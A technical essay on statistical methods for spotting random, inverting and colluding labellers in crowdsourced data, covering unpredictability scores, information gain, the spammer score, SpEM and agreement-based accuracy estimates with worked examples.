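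Getting from raw labels to a ranking takes five steps:

1. Fit the model to the whole table of labels with EM. In Yan and colleagues' version, the M-step has no exact solution, so a numerical optimiser searches for the best weights in each round. The rounds stop when the classifier's weights barely change.
2. Take one labeller and one item that they labelled. Combine the classifier's prediction with everyone else's labels to get the probability of each possible truth.
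3. Use the labeller's estimated error rates to turn this into a probability for the label they gave.
4. Take the negative logarithm, and add up the results over all their items.
5. Repeat for every labeller and sort the scores. The people with the highest scores are the least predictable.

Step 2 leaves out the labeller's answer but keeps the error rates already estimated for everyone, so the model needs fitting only once. This saves a lot of computation, but the labeller's own labels still influence the predictions of those same labels.

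### A worked example

Suppose half of the items have the true label 1, the features are no help, and two peers are each right 80 per cent of the time. Both peers answer 1 with probability 0.64 if the true label is 1 and 0.04 if it is 0. When they both answer 1, the true label is therefore 1 with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. A third labeller who is also right 80 per cent of the time will then answer 1 with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76.

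The item adds 0.27 nats to the third labeller's score if they answer 1, and 1.45 if they answer 0. When the two peers disagree, which happens on 32 per cent of items, their labels cancel out and either answer adds 0.69. On average, the third labeller scores 0.59 nats per item.

A person who tosses a coin scores 0.69 nats on every item, because the model has learned that their accuracy is one half and so always gives their answer a probability of one half. The careful labeller's score is on average only 0.10 nats per item better, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between items. Over 100 items, the careful labeller's expected total is 59, give or take 4, against 69 for the coin-tosser. Over ten items, the totals are 5.9, give or take 1.3, and 6.9. The careful labeller scores worse than the coin-tosser about 1 per cent of the time with 100 items and 22 per cent of the time with ten. In a project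 with 500 such honest labellers, even the 1 per cent rate means that about five would score worse than a coin-tosser.

With more peers, the true label for each item is clearer, so a careful labeller is easier to predict. The table holds everyone's accuracy at 80 per cent. Its last column gives the approximate number of items at which a careful labeller has a 1 per cent chance of scoring worse than a coin-tosser.

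| Peers per item | Careful labeller's expected score per item | Advantage over a coin-tosser | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.627 | 0.066 | 150 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.100 | 95 |
| 3 | 0.568 | 0.126 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.155 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.183 | 50 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.193 | 45 |

Going from one peer to three halves the number of items needed, but going from five to ten saves only about ten items. With unlimited peers, the model would identify the true label of every item, and the only remaining uncertainty would be whether the labeller gives that label. These figures also assume that the project knows everyone's error rates exactly, and it would need more items if it had to estimate them.

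Mediocre labellers are harder to distinguish from coin-tossers. With two peers as before, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time has an expected score of 0.683 per item, only 0.01 below the coin-tosser's. Yan and colleagues likewise say that the score can fail to distinguish a uniformly unreliable person from a spammer.

### Experiments with simulated adversaries

Subramanian and colleagues tested the score on two medical datasets. The first was the set of 75 mammograms read by three doctors, which Yan and colleagues describe as 28 positive and 47 negative cases. The algorithm did not see the biopsy results. The second contained 1,057 passages from electronic medical records. People judged from each passage whether the patient had atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and an expert's assessment served as the truth.

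The researchers added simulated labellers to both datasets. Each one took the true label of each item and reversed it with a fixed flip probability. A labeller with a flip probability of 0 is always right, one with 0.5 guesses at random, and one with 1 is always wrong. The paper's plots show results for different flip probabilities, with up to nine of these labellers added at a time.

On the mammograms, an added labeller with a flip probability of 0.4 was harder to predict than the three real doctors. When the researchers instead flipped the first doctor's labels with probability 0.4, the predicted probabilities of that doctor's labels fell.

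The real labellers' scores stayed fairly constant as the number of simulated labellers and their flip probability changed. The simulated labellers' scores peaked at a flip probability of 0.5 and were symmetric about it, regardless of how many were added. The results were similar on three public benchmark datasets from the UCI repository (Housing, Ionosphere and Glass), which have no human labellers, so the honest ones were simulated too.

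Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot separate a consistently good labeller from one who consistently gives the opposite of the truth. This symmetry follows from the formula. In the worked example, a person who is right only 20 per cent of the time would answer 1 with probability 0.24 when both peers answer 1. The model has learned this, so it predicts their 0s exactly as well as it predicts a careful labeller's 1s, and the expected score is again 0.59. Random labellers get the highest scores, so Yan and colleagues' name for the score fits better than "adversarial score".

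The honest labellers' steady scores don't show that the model has recovered the correct labels. If the model mistakes the inverters' answers for the truth, it treats the doctors as the ones who invert and can still predict their labels well. In the worked example, adding nine perfect inverters would lower a careful person's score from 0.59 to 0.50, the same drop as adding nine perfect labellers. The trained classifier's accuracy did fall considerably when a large share of labellers consistently flipped their labels.

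The short paper leaves out much of what a project would need to use the score as a detector. It plots the scores but proposes no threshold for flagging a labeller, and it doesn't report how many bad labellers a threshold would catch or how many honest ones it would wrongly flag. It also doesn't compare the score with a simpler detector. The simulated adversaries suit the model well, since each errs independently of the others and at the same rate on every item. Yan and colleagues' longer paper tests the same kind of adversary and explicitly excludes collusion.

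### Predictable but useless

None of the simulated labellers behaved like Dan. A model that gives each person a full confusion matrix soon learns that Dan answers 1 whatever the truth is, and predicts every one of his labels with probability 1. His score is therefore 0, the best possible. With two peers of accuracy 0.8, a labeller who is never wrong scores 0.37 per item, because the peers' mistakes make the truth uncertain, so ranking by unpredictability makes Dan look more trustworthy than a perfect labeller.

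Simpler models of the labellers catch Dan only sometimes. If each person has a single accuracy and the classes are balanced, Dan, who labels every item 1, is right half the time, so the model gives him the accuracy of a coin toss and he scores 0.69. If 90 per cent of the true labels are 1, his estimated accuracy rises to 0.9. With the same two peers, he then scores 0.22 per item, compared with 0.54 for a person who is right 80 per cent of the time on both classes. The model that Subramanian and colleagues used can fail to catch him even with balanced classes, because it lets accuracy depend on the features. If the features separate the classes well, the model can estimate that Dan is nearly always right on items that look like 1s and nearly always wrong on items that look like 0s, and it will then predict his answers almost perfectly.

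The remedy is to compare each prediction with the labeller's own base rate, which is how often they give that label overall. If $n_k$ is the number of items that $k$ labelled, the average gain is

$$G_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_i \ln\frac{p(y_i^{(k)}\mid y_i^{(-k)},x_i)}{p(y_i^{(k)})}$$

The base rate already predicts Dan's labels perfectly, so his peers' labels can't improve the prediction, and his gain is 0. The next table applies this to six labellers, using full confusion matrices, balanced classes, no features and two peers of accuracy 0.8. All figures are expected nats per item.

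| Labeller | Score given the peers' labels | Score from the base rate alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.374 | 0.693 | 0.319 |
| Right 80 per cent of the time | 0.593 | 0.693 | 0.100 |
| Right 20 per cent of the time | 0.593 | 0.693 | 0.100 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Answers 1 nine times in ten, whatever the truth | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Always answers 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

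The raw score ranks the labellers in the last two rows of the table above everyone else. The gain ranks all three random labellers equal last, but it doesn't distinguish the inverting labeller from the careful one.

Without features, the average gain over many items approaches the mutual information between a person's labels and their peers' labels. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) bases a family of payment schemes on it. It argues that, with a suitable measure of information, no untruthful strategy can increase the information that one person's reports carry about another's. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) notes that a score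 called correlated agreement is also a kind of mutual information.

The 2005 scheme needs no correction to handle Dan, because it predicts the peer's report from his. His answer never changes, so it doesn't help predict the peer's, and the log loss is 0.69 nats, the same as for a coin toss. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time would lower it to 0.63. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same direction of prediction to language models and also subtracts the base rate. It scores one model's answer by how much that answer raises the log probability of another model's answer, as judged by a panel of models.

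Features complicate the choice of base rate. Suppose someone answers 1 for every photo taken at night and 0 for every photo taken by day, whether or not there is a pedestrian. Brightness predicts this person's answers perfectly, giving them a large gain over their overall base rate. A project could instead use the person's base rate among similar items, $p(y_i^{(k)}\mid x_i)$, which reduces the gain to 0. But if the features almost determine the true label, peers' labels add little to anyone's prediction, and careful labellers lose nearly all their gain too.

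### Measuring information about the truth

The mutual information between a person's labels and their peers' labels depends on the peers as well as the person. *Pay by the Bit* (Waterhouse, 2013) instead proposes using the mutual information between a person's labels and the true labels. The project doesn't have the true labels, but it can calculate this quantity from the estimated share of each class and the person's estimated confusion matrix. A labeller who is right 80 per cent of the time on balanced classes provides 0.193 nats per item. In the earlier table, their advantage over a coin-tosser approached this limit as peers were added.

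Waterhouse gives the example of a labeller who always recognises one class but mistakes half of the other class for it. With balanced classes, this labeller is right 75 per cent of the time and provides 0.31 bits (0.22 nats) of information per item. A labeller who is right 80 per cent of the time with evenly spread errors provides less, because the first labeller's lower accuracy is offset by always being right when they assign an item to the other class.

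Waterhouse also applied the measure to the medical data from Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper, in which five people assessed 45 patients' fitness for anaesthesia on a four-point scale. Knowing a patient's correct category was worth 1.67 bits, and a single judgement provided between 0.94 and 1.15 bits, depending on who made it. Some wrong judgements still carried information. If a person often confuses two neighbouring categories, their choice of one makes the other more likely and rules out the rest.

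Ipeirotis (2011) dealt with constant labellers differently, by replacing each label with the probabilities of the true classes given that label. One worker labelled every item G, whichever of four classes it belonged to. A G from this worker leaves each class with a 25 per cent chance, while a G from a good worker means a 99 per cent chance of class G and a 1 per cent chance of one other class. The expected cost of a label is the chance that two classes drawn at random from these probabilities differ, which is 0.75 for the constant labeller's G and 0.0198 for the good worker's.

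### Do these scores rank real people correctly?

The mathematics guarantees that the gain is right on average, but a project has to judge people on the particular labels they gave. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested whether peer-based scores ranked people correctly. They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' submissions per assignment from 0 to 10, then compared each student's score with the squared error of their grades.

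When everyone graded honestly, the simplest method, which scored students by how far their grades were from the average grade for each submission, did best. Most methods from the peer-prediction literature did much worse. One exception used the same kind of logarithmic ratio as $G_k$, with probabilities taken from a statistical model of grading, and it mostly did better than counting how often two students gave the same grade. It lost this advantage when the ratio came from raw counts of pairs of grades. The results were similar, though noisier, on four semesters of real grades from an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

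The methods ranked differently when students tried to game the scores. Under the simplest method, a student could climb the ranking by moving every grade towards the expected class average. When most students gave full marks to everything, a student could improve their rank by doing the same under every leading method except the logarithmic one. Under that method, no strategy tested gave a student more than a negligible average gain in rank. A project that expects only honest error may therefore do well with distance from the average, but one that expects some labellers to give every item the same label has good reason to use the logarithmic method. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a grade on an 11-point scale can be close to the truth without matching it.

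### Estimating the gain from a few items

Estimates of mutual information from small samples tend to be too high, because even unrelated answers show some association by chance. When two people give yes-or-no labels independently, the estimate from raw counts averages roughly $1/(2n)$ nats, where $n$ is the number of items they share. With ten shared items, that is 0.05 nats, although the true value is 0. By comparison, the true value for two labellers who are each right 80 per cent of the time is only 0.066. With 100 shared items, the error shrinks to 0.005.

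No correction removes this bias entirely, because the standard measure of mutual information has no estimator that is right on average for a fixed number of items. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) show this in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* and look for other measures that do have one. They require a measure to be zero when reports are independent and never to rise when a person distorts their answers. For yes-or-no labels with three or fewer shared items, the only such measure is always zero. With four or five items there is exactly one useful measure, apart from rescaled versions of it, and with six or more there are others.

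One measure uses the determinant of a table showing how often two labellers give each pair of answers. For example, two labellers who are each right 80 per cent of the time might both answer 1 on 34 per cent of items, both answer 0 on another 34 per cent, and disagree in each direction on 16 per cent. The determinant is then 0.34² − 0.16², or 0.09. If one of them always gives the same answer, a row or column of the table is all zeros, so the determinant is 0.

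*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) proves that, with a score based on this determinant, differences in labellers' expected scores are proportional to differences in their true quality. This holds if labellers' errors are conditionally independent and at least three labellers are informative. The score requires at least twice as many items as there are possible labels, so four items are enough for yes-or-no questions.

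Even when a method's expected scores are exactly right, individual scores can be too noisy to use. The determinant method needs at least 22 items when there are 11 possible grades, but the students in Burrell and Schoenebeck's study graded only four per assignment. Burrell and Schoenebeck had to modify the method heavily, because otherwise it would have given every student a score of 0. Even after the changes, it did not rank students particularly well.

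A project can also test a labeller's gain against chance directly by shuffling the person's answers among the items they labelled many times and recomputing the gain after each shuffle. If the real gain is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is little sign that the labels are related to anyone else's. Dan's answers are all the same, so shuffling doesn't change them and his real gain can never be higher than the shuffled ones.

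### Scoring on the data used for fitting

The five steps use the same labels to fit the model and to calculate the scores. The probability of all the labels is the probability of everyone else's labels multiplied by the probability of labeller $k$'s labels given theirs. Only the second factor depends on $k$'s estimated error rates. Maximising the likelihood with EM therefore sets $k$'s error rates to the values that make $k$'s unpredictability score as low as possible, given the estimates for everyone else.

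Under a standard large-sample approximation, fitting a labeller's error rates lowers their score by about half a nat per parameter on average, compared with using the true rates. Yan and colleagues' mammogram data have eight features, so each labeller has nine parameters and the reduction is about 4.5 nats. For comparison, the difference between a careful labeller and a coin-tosser in the worked example would be 7.5 nats over 75 items. The reduction is similar for every labeller, so it may not change their ranking much, but it can make a coin-tosser's labels look informative.

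The problem could be much worse for the medical records. Yan and colleagues list 323 features for them, which gives 324 parameters per labeller and a reduction of about 162 nats. The approximation is poor with so many parameters, but 162 nats is more than the 106 that would separate the careful labeller from the coin-tosser over 1,057 passages. Subramanian and colleagues don't mention setting any items aside for scoring.

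Cross-validation avoids the problem. The project splits the items into, say, five groups, fits the model on four, scores everyone's labels on the fifth, and then rotates. Goh and colleagues already do this for the classifier in CROWDLAB. On items the model has not seen, any coincidences it has learned make its predictions worse, so a random labeller tends to score slightly above 0.69 per item instead of below. Cross-validation requires more computation. It also leaves slightly less data for each fit, which matters most for people who labelled only a few items.

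### Unequal workloads

Because $S_k$ is a sum, it grows with the number of items a person labels. In the worked example, a careful labeller with 400 items would score about 237 and a coin-tosser with 50 items would score 35. Ranking by the total would therefore put the careful labeller above the coin-tosser on the list of suspects.

Dividing by the number of items fixes this, but averages over few items vary more. The standard deviation of the careful labeller's average is 0.13 with ten items and 0.02 with 400. People who have labelled few items therefore fill both ends of a ranking by average. If 100 careful people label ten items each, about 22 of them will look worse than a coin-tosser.

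The total gain helps show how much evidence there is. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between a model where the person's labels are related to their peers' and one where they are not. For a careful labeller with two peers, the expected total is 10 nats over 100 items, a ratio of about 22,000 to 1. Over ten items it is 1 nat, or less than 3 to 1. A project could use the average gain to judge how good a labeller is, and the total to decide whether it has enough data to judge them.

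Confidence intervals serve the same purpose. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, compare a worker who made one mistake in three tasks with another who made ten in 30. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but the case for dismissing the second is much stronger. Even with known answers, a project would need about 240 tasks to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points at 90 per cent confidence. Joglekar and colleagues calculate such intervals without known answers, from how often workers disagree. On two of three real datasets, the intervals contained the workers' observed error rates at least as often as the confidence level required. On the third, they did so slightly less often than required, but only at confidence levels below 70 per cent.

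Burrell and Schoenebeck divided each student's score by the number of grades that student gave. They also left out students who graded nothing in some part of the semester, which removed 37 of 86 students in one semester. A crowdsourcing project that used the same exclusion rule might exclude many of the labellers who most need checking, such as those who label a few items badly and leave.

Labellers also differ in how many peers they share items with, and this affects their scores. In the worked example, a careful labeller averages 0.63 nats per item with one peer and 0.51 with ten, for equally good work. Subtracting the base rate does not correct for this, because the gain still rises from 0.07 to 0.18. It would be fairer to compare each labeller's score with the score expected of someone with 80 per cent accuracy on the same items and with the same peers.

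## Random labellers, inverting labellers and the need for an honest majority

An inverting labeller gets as high an average gain $G_k$ as a careful one, because both labellers' answers depend on the truth. With yes-or-no labels, someone who is always wrong, like Eve, is as informative as someone who is always right, if the project knows which is which. A random labeller like Carla is no help even when the project knows that she guesses. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) points out that once a project has identified the spammers, it needs only the reliable workers' answers.

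The log-odds weights that EM gives to labellers' votes have the same symmetry. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) prove that when both labels are equally common and each labeller's accuracy $a$ is known, no estimate is more accurate than a vote in which each labeller has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. Accuracies of 80, 50 and 20 per cent give weights of 1.39, 0 and −1.39.

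Random labellers also increase the number of labels a project needs by more than inverters do. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures a crowd's quality by the average of $(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is the probability that a labeller is right, and shows that the number of labels needed per item grows in inverse proportion to it. If everyone is right 80 per cent of the time, the quality is 0.36. Replacing three people in ten with inverters who are right 20 per cent of the time doesn't change the quality, but replacing them with coin-tossers lowers it to about 0.25, so the project needs about 40 per cent more labels.

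### The spammer score

*Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2011) turns the definition of a random labeller into a score. A person with sensitivity $\alpha$ and specificity $\beta$ answers 1 with probability $\alpha$ when the truth is 1, and with probability $1-\beta$, the false positive rate, when it is 0. For a random labeller, these two probabilities are equal, so $\alpha+\beta-1=0$. Squaring the left-hand side gives the spammer score:

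$$S=(\alpha+\beta-1)^2$$

Despite the name, a low score is bad. Random labellers score near 0, and perfect labellers score 1. The plot shows Ben (B), Carla (C) and Eve (E), and dots mark the diagonal where the two probabilities are equal.

```
sensitivity
1.0 |                       .
0.8 |                   .
0.7 B               C
0.5 |           .
0.3 |       .
0.2 |   .
0.0 +-----------------------E
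    0          0.5          1
        false positive rate
```

The score is the square of a point's vertical distance from the diagonal. Ben, with a sensitivity of 2/3 and no false positives, scores 0.44. Carla is on the diagonal and scores 0. Eve is as far below it as possible, so she scores 1. Dan would be in the top right corner, which is also on the diagonal, and would score 0. This score therefore detects the constant labeller, whom the unpredictability score can miss.

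With more than two classes, the score compares every pair of rows in the confusion matrix, adds up the squared differences and rescales the total so that a perfect labeller gets 1 and a labeller whose rows are all identical gets 0. A labeller who always swaps cats and dogs but gets everything else right also scores 1. Someone who always picks at random among the wrong labels would score 1 with two classes, but scores only 0.25 with three and 0.01 with ten, because each answer rules out only one label.

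Raykar and Yu simulated 500 items labelled by ten good, ten random and ten inverting labellers. The random labellers all ranked at the bottom by spammer score, while the inverters ranked low by accuracy. In a real dataset, 39 people labelled 108 photos as one of two bird species. One person ranked last by accuracy but near the middle by spammer score, and the estimated error rates showed that this person was swapping the labels.

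Scores are less certain for people who have labelled few items, so Raykar and Yu recalculated the scores on 100 resampled versions of the data and ranked people by the lower end of their 95 per cent interval. This stops a newcomer from reaching the top by luck, but it also ranks careful newcomers near the spammers, so a low rank alone is a poor reason to dismiss someone.

### Removing spammers while estimating the labels

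A project could run EM, calculate everyone's score and delete the people with the lowest scores. In their 2012 paper, Raykar and Yu object that the right cut-off is unclear and that the spammers will already have distorted the estimates for everyone else. Their algorithm, SpEM, alternates between estimating and removing. It starts from a prior that pulls each labeller towards the diagonal:

$$p(\alpha_t,\beta_t\mid\lambda_t)\propto e^{-\lambda_t(\alpha_t+\beta_t-1)^2/2}$$

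The larger $\lambda_t$ is, the stronger the pull on labeller $t$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Include everyone, set each $\lambda_t$ to one divided by the number of items, and start each item's probability at the share of votes for 1.
2. Run EM until the estimates settle. The M-step now balances the evidence from the labels against the pull towards the diagonal.
3. Recalculate each $\lambda_t$. For people near the diagonal, it is roughly one divided by the sum of their spammer score and the variance of the estimate of $\alpha_t+\beta_t$.
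4. Remove anyone whose $\lambda_t$ exceeds a tenth of the number of items they labelled.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the remaining labellers until the estimates barely change.

The process reinforces itself. A random labeller's low score raises $\lambda_t$, which moves the next estimate closer to the diagonal and raises $\lambda_t$ again. For a good or inverting labeller, $\lambda_t$ falls and the effect weakens. When data are scarce, the rule can also remove weak but honest labellers. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time on both classes would probably be removed after 100 items but kept after 1,000.

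Raykar and Yu tested SpEM on 100 simulated items with five good labellers, whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.65 and 0.85, and up to 100 spammers. SpEM found almost 90 per cent of the spammers. Ordinary EM found about 40 per cent when the researchers flagged everyone whose estimated $\alpha+\beta-1$ was within 0.05 of zero. That cut-off explains much of the gap. On 100 balanced items, chance alone moves a coin-tosser's estimate by about 0.1 either way, so only about 38 per cent of coin-tossers would be flagged even if the true labels were known. The detection rate doesn't count good labellers removed by mistake.

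SpEM improved spammer detection more than it improved the recovered labels. Its labels were more accurate than EM's mainly when over 70 per cent of the labellers were spammers, and this advantage disappeared as the number of items grew. EM already gives random labellers little weight, so removing them helps mostly when their error rates are hard to estimate. On the bird photos, SpEM removed 11 of the 39 people and got 91 per cent of the labels right, compared with 90 per cent for EM and 76 per cent for majority vote. On three other real datasets, its accuracy equalled EM's. A project may still want to remove spammers to avoid paying them for more answers.

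### Remove, down-weight or invert

A project can remove a suspect labeller's answers, give them less weight or reverse them. Removal requires a cut-off. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) ranks people by estimated reliability and treats the lowest $k$ as spammers. Jagabathula and colleagues removed up to ten suspects from each of five real datasets, which improved the accuracy of six aggregation methods by 9.8 per cent on average. Weighting avoids the cut-off. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reports that, in data where people compare pairs of items, methods that estimate each person's competence coped with added spammers, while most others did much worse.

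Suppose one honest labeller, who is right 70 per cent of the time, labels a photo 0 (no pedestrian), and another, who is right 60 per cent of the time, labels it 1 (pedestrian). A suspect with an estimated accuracy of 10 per cent also answers 0. If both labels are equally common, the two honest answers give odds of 3/7 × 6/4, or 0.64 to 1, that the photo shows a pedestrian. How much the suspect's answer changes those odds depends on how the project treats it.

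| Treatment of the suspect's answer | Multiply the odds by | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 1 | 0.39 |
| Down-weight it, as if the suspect were right 55 per cent of the time | 0.45/0.55 | 0.34 |
| Invert it, using the estimated accuracy of 10 per cent | 0.9/0.1 | 0.85 |
| Trust it, as if the suspect were right 90 per cent of the time | 0.1/0.9 | 0.07 |

If the suspect does invert, only inversion uses the information in their answer, and it changes the estimated label from 0 to 1. But if the suspect inverted their first 100 answers and then started answering honestly, the correct probability that the label is 1 is 0.07, and inversion gives 0.85. Removing the suspect gives 0.39, which is a smaller error. An adversary who knows that the project inverts suspects could exploit this by building up a bad record and then answering honestly. Estimating a single accuracy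 per person also misses people who label carefully at first and then guess.

Inversion also backfires when there are too few labels to tell an inverter from a mediocre labeller. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2016) tested two versions of ELICE, a method that judges each worker on a few items labelled by experts. ELICE 1 down-weights poor workers, and ELICE 2 inverts the answers of those who are mostly wrong. In each of the tasks below, six Mechanical Turk workers labelled 100 images, eight of which had expert labels.

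| Task | Workers' error rates | Majority vote | ELICE 1 | ELICE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Asian face | Some below 15%, the rest above 48% | 52% | 68% | 76% |
| Malignant tumour or not | Two below 33%, four above 55% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
| Multiracial face or other | 30–50% | 65% | 67% | 57% |

In the last task, nobody was worse than chance, so inverting answers could not have helped. Yet a worker who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of getting three or fewer of eight items right. Among six such workers, about one on average would look like an inverter. Inverting that worker's answers by mistake is especially harmful in ELICE 2, which gives every answer, reversed or not, a weight of at least 0.5, while the best worker's weight is just under 1. Log-odds weights are safer because they shrink to zero as the estimated accuracy approaches one half.

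### Why labels alone cannot identify the honest camp

Inverting the right people requires knowing which camp is honest, and the labels cannot settle that on their own. Let labeller $t$ have accuracy $a_t$. If the true label of item $i$ is $z_i$, the probability of the label that $t$ gave is

$$p(y_i^{(t)}\mid z_i)=\begin{cases}a_t & \text{if } y_i^{(t)}=z_i\\ 1-a_t & \text{if } y_i^{(t)}\neq z_i\end{cases}$$

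The probability of the whole table stays the same if we swap every true label, so that $z_i$ becomes $1-z_i$, and replace every $a_t$ with $1-a_t$. A label that matched the old truth doesn't match the new one, so its probability is $1-(1-a_t)=a_t$, as before. A label that didn't match the old truth matches the new one, and its probability is still $1-a_t$. If the model also includes the share of items in each class, we swap those two shares as well.

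Ben, for example, gave five correct labels and one wrong one. With an accuracy of 5/6, the probability of his row is $(5/6)^5 \times 1/6$, or 0.067. In the mirror image, his accuracy is 1/6 and only his answer on photo 4 is right, so the probability is $1/6 \times (5/6)^5$, which is also 0.067. Ana is then always wrong, and Eve is always right.

With separate sensitivity and specificity, the swap turns $\alpha$ into $1-\beta$ and $\beta$ into $1-\alpha$. On the plot, this reflects every labeller across the diagonal, so their distances from it and their spammer scores stay the same. The swap also leaves the unpredictability score of Subramanian and colleagues unchanged. Collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict every future label equally well.

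A method that mistakes inverting labellers for honest ones can separate two classes almost perfectly and still get nearly every label wrong, because it swaps the classes. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi simulated 20 labellers on a chess dataset of 3,196 items, with more than 70 per cent of the labellers random or malicious. Dawid–Skene got 0.1 per cent of the labels right, so reversing all its answers would have given 99.9 per cent. ELICE 2 got about 98 per cent right with the help of eight known labels. A similar reversal seems to have happened on real data in Bonald and Combes's experiments, where one algorithm had an error rate of 89 per cent when judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 10 per cent for majority vote.

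### What breaks the tie

The usual solution is to assume an honest majority. Karger and colleagues require the average accuracy to be above one half, because a crowd that is always wrong would also have a perfect quality score of 1. Starting EM from the majority vote builds in a similar assumption. However, most of a crowd can be honest while its average accuracy is below one half. Three honest people who are right 55 per cent of the time outnumber two perfect inverters, but the average accuracy of the five is 0.33. An algorithm that relies on the average being above one half would favour the inverters' labels.

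A thin margin may also be too small to detect. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 labellers and 10,000 items, with each labeller covering about a quarter of the items. Two labellers were right 95 per cent of the time, two were right 5 per cent of the time, and the other 46 were right 51 per cent of the time. The first four cancelled out, so the other 46 had to break the tie. EM with a carefully chosen start mislabelled 40 per cent of items, compared with 18 per cent for the ideal vote, which uses the labellers' true accuracies. A method based on pairwise agreement mislabelled 19 per cent. When the 46 were right 58 per cent of the time, EM's error rate fell to 13 per cent, almost the same as the ideal vote's.

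One trusted labeller can replace the assumption of an honest majority. This person doesn't have to be very accurate, because they only have to show which of two opposite solutions is correct. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of agreeing with the correct solution on more than half of ten items.

A few verified items work in the same way. Suppose the better of the two solutions has 95 per cent of the labels right. Checking one randomly chosen verified item identifies that solution with probability 0.95, and taking the majority of three raises this to 0.99. The eight expert labels in the task with multiracial faces were too few to judge each worker, but eight can be plenty for choosing between two complete solutions. But if the crowd consists of groups that share no items, each group has its own mirror-image solution and needs its own check.

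A project that knows how common each label is can also use this to choose between a solution and its mirror image. If about 10 per cent of its photos show a pedestrian, it can reject a solution in which 90 per cent do. This doesn't work when the classes are balanced, because the mirror image is then balanced too.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows adversaries to outnumber honest labellers, but it needs other assumptions. Every honest labeller must be better than random and follow the Dawid–Skene model, while the adversaries must depart from it. For yes-or-no labels, there must also be at least five honest labellers. Inverters who err independently at a steady rate fit the Dawid–Skene model as well as honest labellers do, so checking for departures from the model cannot detect them.

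## Finding adversaries in the pattern of pairwise agreement

Colluders don't fit the Dawid–Skene model, because they agree with one another more often than would be expected from their accuracies. A project can look for this excess in the agreement matrix, which records how often each pair of labellers gives the same label to items they both labelled. The project can also use this matrix to estimate the labellers' accuracies without EM.

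### From agreement to accuracy

Write the two labels as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Labeller $t$'s answer is then the true label multiplied by $c_i^{(t)}$, which is +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. When we multiply two people's answers to the same item, the truth drops out, because $z_i^2=1$:

$$y_i^{(s)}y_i^{(t)}=z_i^2\,c_i^{(s)}c_i^{(t)}=c_i^{(s)}c_i^{(t)}$$

If $t$ is right with probability $a_t$ whatever the true label, the average of $c_i^{(t)}$ is $a_t-(1-a_t)$, or $2a_t-1$. Under conditional independence, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

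$$E\big[y_i^{(s)}y_i^{(t)}\big]=(2a_s-1)(2a_t-1)$$

We call $2a-1$ the labeller's skill. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses at random and −1 for someone who is always wrong. The left-hand side can be computed without true labels because it is the share of items on which the two labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree. An agreement rate of $r$ therefore gives $2r-1$.

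Suppose three new labellers, Fay, Gus and Hal, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and therefore skills of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Fay and Gus agree on 74 per cent of items, Fay and Hal on 66 per cent, and Gus and Hal on 62 per cent. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who knows only these numbers can multiply the two that involve Fay and divide by the third, which cancels the skills of Gus and Hal:

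$$\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64=0.8^2$$

Fay's skill is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 0.9. The same calculation gives squared skills of 0.36 (0.6²) for Gus and 0.16 (0.4²) for Hal.

In a larger crowd, the products form a rank-one matrix, meaning that every column is a multiple of every other column. The diagonal is an exception because people always agree with themselves, so each entry is 1 instead of the square of that person's skill. Taking the square root doesn't determine the sign of each skill, so the mirror-image problem returns. Bonald and Combes resolve it by assuming that the average skill is positive.

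At least three people must have some skill for this method to work. If everyone except Fay and Gus guessed at random, the only nonzero product would be 0.48, which could come from skills of 0.8 and 0.6 or from skills of 0.96 and 0.5.

Bonald and Combes based their Triangular Estimation algorithm on this formula. To estimate one person's skill, it uses the two other people whose product is furthest from zero, because the formula divides by that product and dividing by a small number magnifies errors. With 100 shared items, the measured product for Gus and Hal is typically off by about 0.1. If it came out as 0.14 instead of 0.24, Fay's estimated accuracy would be 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1.

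The algorithm stores only two running totals for each pair, the number of shared items and the sum of the products, so it can update its estimates as labels arrive. It also needs no starting point and can't get stuck in a local optimum. Its main drawback is that it needs pairs of people to label enough of the same items. If each person labels a random quarter of the items, two people share only a sixteenth of them, so the project needs 16 times as many items as it would if everyone labelled everything. Bonald and Combes proved that no other method can improve much on this.

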